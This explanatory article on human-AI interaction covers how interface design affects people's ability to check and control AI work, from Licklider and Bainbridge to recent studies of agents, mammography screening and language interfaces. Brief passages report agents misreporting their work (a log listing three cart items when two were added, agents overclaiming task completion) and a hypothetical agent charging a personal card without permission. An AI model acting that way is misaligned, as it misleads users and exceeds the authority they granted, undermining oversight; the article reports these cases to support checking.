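# Working with AI: how interface design shapes what people can check and control

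## What it takes to check and control a machine's work

The field of human-AI interaction studies how people direct, follow and judge the work of artificial intelligence systems. Much of it concerns the interface, the screens, messages, buttons and text boxes through which a person tells a system what to do and finds out what it has done. For most of the history of computing, people did the work themselves, using computers as tools. AI systems now write reports, recommend treatments and change computer programs, and people increasingly give the instructions and decide whether to accept the result. They therefore need to be able to check the work (find out whether it is right) and control it (change or stop it). Researchers still analyze both abilities with ideas from three papers published between 1960 and 1985.

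### Licklider's division of labor

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time had gone into getting ready to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way. He spent several hours converting their figures into a common form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. Licklider observed only himself, and he hoped he was not typical.

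Licklider used this record to plan how people and computers would share work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work between decisions, such as turning a hypothesis into a model, testing it against data and drawing the graphs. People would also handle very improbable situations for which the computer had no procedure. Licklider pointed out that the combined probability of such situations is often too high to neglect.

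He also saw that such a partnership would need a new kind of instruction. Programmers gave computers an exact sequence of steps, whereas people give one another goals and some way of telling when the job is finished. Computers now accept goals too. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, most of which it works out itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window in which typed commands run programs). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that until the last couple of years the public could use AI models only as question-and-answer chatbots, whereas current products run the code they write, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

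Giving a machine a goal takes less effort than dictating every step, but the person has to find out afterwards which steps the machine took. Licklider could judge his graph in seconds partly because he had made the conversions himself and knew what the numbers meant. If a machine had converted one of the six experiments wrongly, the graph would have looked just as clear.

### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

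*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two distances that a person has to cross to use any machine. The first, the *gulf of execution*, lies between what the person wants and what the interface lets them express or do. Its width depends on the task as well as the machine. To play middle C, a pianist presses one key, but a violinist has to draw the bow across the right string with a finger in exactly the right place, so the violin has the wider gulf. For adding a slight waver to the pitch, the piano has the wider gulf, because the violinist's finger is on the string and the pianist only sets a hammer moving.

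The *gulf of evaluation* is the gap between what a system shows and what a person needs to know to judge what it did. For example, someone filling a tank may want to control how fast the water rises. A meter that shows only the current level gives them the necessary information, but they have to read it repeatedly and work out the rate in their head. A display of the rate matches their goal and shows what they need directly.

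Practice makes it easier to translate an intention into commands, but it doesn't narrow the gulf between the two. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks of deleting a word, finds that their fingers have typed "dw", and asks what could be more direct. The expert has memorized the translation that a newcomer still has to work out. A designer who tests an interface only on experienced users will credit the interface for ease that comes from their practice.

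Checking depends on the gulf of evaluation, and control depends on the gulf of execution. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) illustrates both with an agent that books a flight. The message "Your flight is confirmed" does little to help the traveler check the booking, since it omits the price and arrival time. A better message would state that the flight costs $350 and lands 30 minutes after the traveler's deadline. The traveler would then know what was wrong, but would still need a way to fix it, such as a button labeled "Find an earlier flight".

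Checking and controlling a machine's work also depend on each other. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that a user has to find an error before correcting it. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave eight people an experimental agent that worked in Microsoft Excel one step at a time, highlighted the cells it changed and let the user correct any single step. Four complained that the computed values hid the logic behind them. Five hesitated to make corrections because they could not predict how an edit would affect later steps. The study is too small to show how common this hesitation is.

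An agent's interface usually bridges the gulf of evaluation with a *trace*, a record of the agent's steps, reasons, screenshots and sources. A trace can be wrong. In one session run by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked a browser-operating agent to order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the written log that three items had gone into the cart and believed it, but the browser showed two. The log was part of the agent's output, so it also needed to be checked, in this case against the cart.

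### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Licklider had assigned the rare, unforeseen cases to people. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked whether people could still handle such cases once machines had taken over everything else. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks. In both settings, an operator watches automatic controls and steps in when they fail.

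Her argument begins with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The designer automates whatever is possible and leaves the operator an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, giving little thought to how to support that work. Mostly the operator has to monitor the automatic system, and take over or call someone else when it goes wrong.

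Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. An expert who has only been watching may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing the effect. Operators also have to take over when something has already failed and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained in earlier manual work, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

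An operator who has to step in suddenly also lacks a picture of the current situation. People who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Without that time, the operator must act on minimal information.

Monitoring a machine is harder than it looks because people's attention lapses. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little was happening on it. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

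Even an alert operator has difficulty checking a computer that was installed because it makes certain decisions better than a person does. The computer may weigh more factors, and faster, than anyone can follow as it runs, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why the operator should overrule the computer when they disagree. Bainbridge called checking such decisions "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automation may require the greatest spending on training, because it rarely needs anyone to intervene and so gives people the least practice.

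*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and collects early evidence that their users lose skill in a similar way. The fit is good but incomplete, because Bainbridge's hardest cases involve a process that keeps running while the operator decides what to do. A lawyer who doubts an AI-written contract can usually put it aside and read it properly later, and Bainbridge observed that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Agents bring back some of that pressure. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than a user can meaningfully review them, and that nobody can list all the possible sequences in advance.

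### Relying too much and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* traces the idea to accident analyses from the early years of autopilots. Some pilots accepted the autopilot's output blindly, and others failed to act because it had not alerted them. Similarly, an office reviewer who reads only the passages that a system has flagged will miss the errors in the others.

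*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting output that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that reliance is something a person does, whereas trust is a state of mind. A worker short of time may accept an answer they don't much trust. Automation bias is therefore only one cause of overreliance, and an interface change that lowers people's stated trust may not affect their behavior.

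People who accept an AI's answer may have reached the same answer alone, so many experimenters measure reliance by asking for an answer, showing the AI's advice, and asking again. They can then count how often people switch or measure how far they move toward the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, sees an AI estimate of 200, and settles on 150 has moved halfway, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5. Whether the move was a mistake depends on which estimate was closer to the truth, so a test needs cases with known answers. The AI should be wrong in some cases and right in others, because a warning that made people reject all advice would eliminate overreliance but also stop them from using correct advice.

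### Recommendations, drafts and actions

What a person has to check depends on what the AI hands over. A travel assistant might recommend a flight, draft the request for a manager's approval, or buy the ticket.

A *recommendation* is a single piece of advice, such as a suggested flight, a diagnosis or a risk score. The person still decides and acts. They have to judge whether the advice is right for the particular case, which may depend on facts the system did not have. Often a correct answer eventually becomes available to compare the advice with.

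A *draft* is a piece of work, such as a report or a computer program, that has no effect until someone uses it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), drawing on work by Simkute and colleagues, describes how knowledge workers shift from producing content to evaluating it when AI writes the drafts. A draft may have no single right version to compare it with, so the reviewer has to look for invented facts, errors in plausible passages, and omissions.

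Plausible drafts are hard to check even for people who know the subject. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect in the agent's code that the supplied tests did not catch. They had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence did not indicate how well they had reviewed the code. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The fix rate is for small, planted defects,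 and it ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another.

An *action* changes something outside the conversation, such as by sending a message, deleting a file or paying a bill. The person then has to check the result, its side effects and whether the agent had permission for what it did. In another of Long and Chilton's invented cases, a user asks an agent to book a conference flight. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's saved personal card without asking and reports only that the flight is booked. The flight is suitable, so someone who checked only the flight would find nothing wrong. Some actions cannot be undone, so checking them is useful before the agent acts.

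An agent's own report of success is weak evidence that it succeeded. In *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), agents built on seven models claimed to have completed their tasks more often than their work passed the official evaluation, by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points.

### The steps of a shared workflow

Handing a task to an agent leaves the checking to be done at other times. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sorts this labor by when it falls. Before the agent starts, someone has to settle how much authority it has and which actions need confirmation. While it runs, the system has to keep enough evidence for a person to notice trouble and intervene. Afterwards someone has to validate the result and repair any unintended effects. A full workflow, from the first decision to the assessment of the whole arrangement, runs as follows:

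1. Divide the work between the person and the AI.
2. State the goal and its limits in a form that the system can use.
3. Review the plan, and allow or refuse important actions before the agent takes them.
4. Watch the agent while it runs, and step in when it goes wrong.
5. Check the finished result, along with any reasons and confidence ratings that the system gives for it.
6. Across repeated use, keep the person's judgment independent of the AI's and keep up the skills that checking requires.
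7. Test whether the person has the information, ability, time and authority to change the outcome.

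## Dividing the work between person and AI

An AI travel assistant could search for flights, choose one, pay for it, or do all three. Someone has to decide which parts it takes over. One method is to compare the abilities of people and machines and give each part of the job to whichever does it better. The American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up such a comparison in a 1951 report on air traffic control, and engineers still call it Fitts's list. They rated people higher at noticing faint signals, recognizing patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines higher at responding quickly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once.

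AI systems now recognize patterns and improvise too, so designers can't rely on the 1951 entries. They have to measure people and the AI on the task at hand, and measure again when the AI changes. But automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) point out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. A researcher who lets an AI find the sources for a report must now judge sources they did not choose. Even a good comparison of search skills would not show whether they can do that.

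### Levels and functions of automation

A designer also has to decide how far the machine's part extends. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance to search for objects underwater and recover them. Their scale of ten levels runs, in simplified form, as follows:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
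2. The computer helps by listing the options.
3. The computer lists the options and suggests one.
4. The computer chooses an action, and the person decides whether to take it.
5. The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job, then tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if they ask.
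9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides that they should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

Small changes in an interface can move a system between levels. If a traveler leaves their desk for an hour without responding, a level 5 system would still be waiting for an answer when they return, while a level 6 system would have gone ahead and paid for the ticket. From level 7 onward, the traveler can only repair the result, and at level 8 they won't ask about a problem unless they already suspect one.

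A single level is a crude description of a job with several parts. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. In their paper of that year, Parasuraman and colleagues divided a job into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. In a hospital, the functions might look like this:

- **Acquiring information:** collecting a patient's records and test results.
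- **Analyzing information:** estimating the patient's risk of infection.
- **Deciding:** choosing a treatment.
- **Acting:** ordering the drug.

The hospital could almost completely automate collecting results and estimating risk, and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. Parasuraman and colleagues judge such a plan mainly by how it affects the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors would do.

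If a system controls what a doctor sees, leaving the decision to the doctor protects the patient less than it may seem to. A doctor who gets only the risk estimate cannot notice that the system left out a test result, so the automated analysis has largely determined the decision before the doctor makes it.

Both schemes still suggest that more automation means less human control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, disputes this. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can have a lot of both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer can preview and adjust the picture, choose when to take it, and delete bad ones. A bicycle gives its rider a lot of control with little automation. An airbag is highly automatic and gives the driver no control, which makes sense because a crash leaves no time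 to decide.

The camera works so well because the preview shows almost exactly what the photographer will get, and a bad picture can simply be deleted. Many AI tasks lack these properties. Most users of Sabouri and colleagues' spreadsheet agent, for example, could not predict the effects of their corrections. Adding controls to a highly automated system gives people more control only if they can tell what the controls will do.

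### Five roles for the user of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. This is separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

To show the difference, they keep the model, its tools and the computer the same and vary only the user's role. In each case, the user wants help researching how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

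| User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search terms, summarizes reports and completes code while the user works | Plans and directs the whole job |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and the shared document, reassigns tasks, or takes over the agent's work |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes, but cannot take over |
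| Approver | Does the work, turning to the user only for missing passwords, important actions and obstacles it cannot get past | Supplies what is missing, and allows or refuses the action |
| Observer | Does all the work and finds its own way around obstacles | Reads the activity log, or shuts the agent down with an emergency switch |

Consultants and approvers answer different kinds of questions. Before writing a report, an agent might ask a consultant what they want in the report. It would tell an approver that it plans a casual document with bullet points, and ask for confirmation. Confirming takes less effort, but the user reacts to a choice the agent has already made. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and agree without thinking.

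Feng and colleagues advise choosing the user's role according to the stakes and what the user wants from the work. The operator role suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and it also suits people learning a skill. Collaboration suits tasks that the agent does unreliably or that people value doing themselves. The approver role suits work with many small decisions where errors do little harm. Feng and colleagues see a case for the user only observing when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, or when evidence shows that human intervention makes the results worse.

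Organizations can use the five roles to decide how strictly to govern an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, adopts all five and calls for more rigorous controls as autonomy increases. One label per agent may be too coarse, just as one level was too coarse for a whole job. For example, an agent could search the web with its user as an observer but need the user's approval to send an email.

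Feng and colleagues also propose assigning an agent's autonomy level by testing how much help it needs. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds approvals, consultation and closer collaboration in turn until the agent reaches a required score. Because Feng and colleagues also argue that a developer may reasonably give an agent less autonomy than it could handle, the result is better read as an upper limit than as a recommendation.

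### When to act, ask or wait

Even after the roles are settled, an agent must repeatedly choose whether to take the next step itself, ask the user, or leave the step to them. In a *mixed-initiative* arrangement, either the person or the system may take the next step. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz derived a rule for making this choice from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

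Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, illustrated the rule with LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. It was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then either opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or waited for the user to click its icon.

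The right choice depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose that the outcomes have the following values, where 1 is the best:

| | User wants the appointment | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 |

Asking before a wanted action scores a little less than simply acting, because it costs the user a moment. An unnecessary question is annoying, but much less so than an unwanted appointment. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the appointment, then 1 − *p* is the probability that they do not. The *expected value* of each option is the average of its two values, weighted by these probabilities:

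- Act: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
- Ask: 0.8 × *p* + 0.7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.1*p*
- Wait: 0.4 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.6*p*

The system should choose the option with the highest expected value. Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, which gives a *p* of about 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1*p* = *p*, which gives a *p* of about 0.78. The system should therefore wait when *p* is below 0.43, ask when it is between 0.43 and 0.78, and act when it is above 0.78.

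At a probability of 0.6, for example, the user probably wants the appointment, but acting is still the worst option. Its expected value is 0.60, compared with 0.64 for waiting and 0.76 for asking. A system that could not ask would act only once the probability reached 0.625.

The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help is worse. When the user wants the appointment, waiting might then have a value of 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the system would start asking once it is 30 percent sure that the user wants it. If the action is a payment that nobody can reverse, a mistake might have a value of −2 instead of 0, and the system should keep asking until it is about 93 percent sure.

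An unnecessary question is worth less when it interrupts a user who is concentrating. If its value falls to 0.5, the system should wait when the probability that the user wants the action is at most 0.56, ask when it is between 0.56 and 0.71, and act when it is higher. The threshold for acting is lower than before because asking has become less attractive. If an unnecessary question were worth less than about 0.33, asking would never be the best option. Horvitz notes that concentration also makes an unwanted action worse, which pushes the threshold for acting back up.

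To limit the damage from a wrong guess, LookOut showed the relevant day, week or month when it could not work out the exact time of a meeting, and let the user fill in the rest. It also delayed its offers, because Horvitz's user studies had shown that people spend longer on long messages before they are ready to schedule anything. Users could set the values or the two thresholds themselves.

The rule depends on accurate estimates. If a system gives a probability of 0.9 in cases where users want the action only 60 percent of the time, it will act when it should ask. Asking also helps only if the user reads the question and answers it correctly, which people who face many approval prompts may stop doing. LookOut's mistakes were easy to undo, since the user could close the calendar. But an agent that guesses wrongly at the start of a long task may build twenty more steps on the guess, so the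 estimated harm of a wrong action should include the work that someone will have to redo.

### Do people and AI work better together?

All of these schemes assume that combining a person with an AI has some benefit. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this assumption in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. They expressed the differences in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

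The combinations of person and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A combination can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than the other. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people and the AI together were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people alone and 73 percent for the AI alone.

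The same researchers also tested people on identifying birds in photographs, with an AI that was again 73 percent accurate. People alone scored 81 percent, and the combination scored 90 percent. The wider set of experiments followed the same pattern. On average, the combination beat both people and AI by 0.46 when people were better alone, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

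In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, adding a human reviewer is least likely to improve accuracy where the AI is strongest. An organization may still need the reviewer for legal, ethical or safety reasons, but the reviewer may not make the decisions more accurate.

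The results also depended on the type of task. When people had to choose among fixed options, the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.27. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did better by 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think this may be because creative work contains routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

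Their explanation suggests splitting decisions into parts as well, but only three of the experiments assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance. Those three showed an average gain of 0.22, but the uncertainty range ran from a sizable loss to a large gain.

Newer experiments have produced a similar overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone.

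In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results than those that didn't, whether the combination was compared with people alone or with the better of the two working alone. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect. The newer finding is promising, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers call for controlled tests.

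Results also varied so much between experiments that neither average can predict what will happen in a particular office or clinic. Someone planning a workflow would learn more from running their own trial of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Without the AI-only group, a combination like the one for hotel reviews would look like a success.

### Dividing the work case by case

Another way to divide the work is to use different procedures for different cases. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested this on mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

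*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. AI-supported screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers, and standard screening detected 73.8 percent. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a negative result. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening also found 29 percent more cancers at screening and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

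The trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a 35 percent decrease and an 18 percent increase. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept the new procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent, and the result narrowly met that standard. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI support (82 against 93), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

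MASAI is strong evidence for the procedure as a whole, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the routing and how much from the marks on the images. It also had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it does not show whether the low-scoring ones needed a radiologist at all.

The routing rule depends heavily on the software's score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, with the newer version 2.1. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score rose from 87.1 to 93.5 percent. The share of interval cancers, which screening had missed, stayed at about 45 percent, so most of them would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. An organization that adopts such a rule needs to check the low-scoring cases too, and to do so again after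 every software update.

Other ways of routing patients may suit other kinds of medicine. In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) cite work by Dai and Singh on using AI to screen low-risk patients before they see a specialist, and to give a second opinion on high-risk patients after the specialist has judged their case. Dai and Singh found that leaving the AI out sometimes gave the best results for patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest. Afroogh and colleagues build on this by proposing that AI work alone on simple, low-risk tasks and critique human decisions on complex, high-risk ones, though they have not tested the full scheme.

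CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a program that will provide more evidence on mammograms. The program began in November and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### Deciding what to do and how to do it

Users of coding agents mostly plan the work themselves and leave the execution to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

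In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and Claude took around ten actions after each. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it also made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions.

People who knew more about the task handed over more work at a time. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for users the classifier rated as experts and five for those it rated as novices. Expertise meant knowledge of the particular task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to follow.

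Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as code that passed its tests. Novices had verified successes in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with intermediate or greater expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. A background in programming mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34 percent were verified successes for people in software jobs, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs.

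These figures fit the idea that people need to understand a task to direct an AI that does it, but they do not prove it, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Claude judged expertise partly by what the user asked it to verify, and a user who asks for tests is also more likely to leave evidence of success. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value to reduce such problems, but it could not see whether anyone later used the code.

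Some people in the study may be handing over decisions they would rather keep. In Long and Chilton's example, a flight-booking agent chose the payment method, which looks like an execution decision, and charged a business trip to a personal card. Before handing over the "how", users need to identify the choices about method that affect their money, their privacy or other people, and keep those for themselves.

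## Telling the AI what is wanted: words, forms and direct manipulation

Once a person has decided which choices to keep, they have to tell the system what to do about the rest. Many people now do this through a *linguistic interface*, in which they say what they want in ordinary language and the system answers in the same way. They could also use a form, which has a separate field for each piece of information, or *direct manipulation*, in which they act on visible objects on a screen, for example by dragging or selecting them, and see the effect at once.

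### One request in three interfaces

Suppose a manager wants to move Thursday's team meeting to the following Tuesday because her colleague Priya is away on Thursday. In a chat window, she might type "Move the team meeting to next week". In a form, she would enter a date, a start time and a length. In an on-screen calendar, she would drag the meeting from Thursday to Tuesday.

| | Chat | Form | Direct manipulation |
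|---|---|---|---|
| What she can express | Anything she can put into words, including reasons and conditions | Anything that has a field | Which meeting to move, and exactly where to |
| What she sees before she commits | Her own sentence | Her entries and any blank fields | The meeting in its new place, beside her other appointments |
| How she corrects a mistake | Writes another message | Changes one field | Drags the meeting again, or clicks "undo" |
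| What stays unstated | The day and time, which meeting if there are several, whether to move later ones too, whether to tell the others, and the reason | Whether to tell the others, what to do if they are busy, and the reason | Whether to move later meetings too, whether to tell the others, and the reason |

The reason for the move is missing from all three, although the chat window had room for it. Without the reason, an assistant could follow the instruction and still move the meeting to another day when Priya is away.

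The interfaces differ most in whether the manager can notice what she has left out. A blank field in a form is easy to see, and she cannot drag a meeting without choosing a time for it. But a sentence that omits the time looks as complete as one that includes it. A sentence would save her a lot of dragging, though, if she had to find a slot that suited 12 people or move 40 meetings around a public holiday.

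### From ELIZA to language models

People have been typing ordinary sentences to computers since the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a program called ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in the user's sentence and rearranging the words according to fixed rules. Users could type anything, but ELIZA had no representation of what they meant and could only reply.

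SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT around 1970, followed typed instructions to move simulated blocks and pyramids around a table. It tracked their positions, so it could often work out what "it" referred to. If the user mentioned "the pyramid" when there were several, SHRDLU replied that it did not know which one they meant. Users could check its work by looking at a picture of the table. The program relied on a world small enough for Winograd to describe completely, and his approach did not carry over to everyday subjects.

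Another early system, Put-That-There, let users speak an action and point to the objects and places involved (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023, *DirectGPT*). It accepted only a small set of commands and sentence structures.

Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, have removed most of these restrictions. They accept almost any wording and attempt almost any task. They also tend to produce a result even when the request is unclear, whereas SHRDLU stopped when it could not tell which pyramid the user meant.

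### The argument over ordinary language

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from the late 1970s, that instructing machines in ordinary language would not make life easier. Communicating across an interface is itself work, so changing the interface can give both person and machine more to do, rather than just dividing a fixed amount of work differently between them.

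Dijkstra also thought that formal notation protected people from their own mistakes. Programming languages had improved when many silly errors began to produce error messages instead of wrong answers. Ordinary language offers no such protection, and he described its "naturalness" as the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He pointed to mathematics, which in his view advanced only after people like Descartes and Leibniz replaced verbal reasoning with symbols.

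He suspected that machines that took instructions in ordinary language would be as difficult to build as to use. Language models now write working programs from such instructions, but his point about error messages still applies. A vague request usually produces a plausible program, and the user has to discover that it does the wrong thing.

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman, who had coined the term "direct manipulation", debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who argued for software agents. They disagreed more about delegation than about language. According to the press release from CHI 97 (1997), the conference that hosted the debate, Shneiderman's side held that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, which direct manipulation gives them and autonomous agents do not. Direct manipulation techniques also had a two-decade record. Maes argued that people had more information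 and tasks than they could manage by hand, and that agents could take over some of this work. She saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation rather than a replacement.

The case for language has become stronger since then. People need not learn any commands, which matters most to those who struggle with conventional software. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment in which a conversational system helped people with low literacy find health information that they could not find with an ordinary search engine. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) adds that people can state a goal to a language model at any level of detail. They can describe only the result and leave the steps to the system, which they cannot do with a calendar or a calculator. This freedom also leads to three kinds of failure.

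### Silent assumptions

A request is *underspecified* if it leaves out something the system needs to know to do what the person wants. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out when they use research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and found 203 cases where someone reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. The first version lacked limits such as a period, place or population in 45 percent of these cases, the precise technical term in 37 percent, and preferences about the answer, such as what to compare, in 33 percent.

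Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three standard test sets. They gave the complete and incomplete versions to three agents and used another AI model to score the agents' reports against what the complete question asked for. Removing limits or technical terms usually lowered the scores significantly, while removing preferences did less harm. But the cited sources supported the agents' claims about as well as they did with the complete questions.

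This makes the failure hard to see. Someone might want to know where home delivery of HIV drugs became common during the COVID-19 pandemic, but not mention the pandemic in the request. The AI could then write an accurate, well-sourced report on home delivery in general, and checking its citations would not reveal the problem. The user has to compare the report with the question they had in mind.

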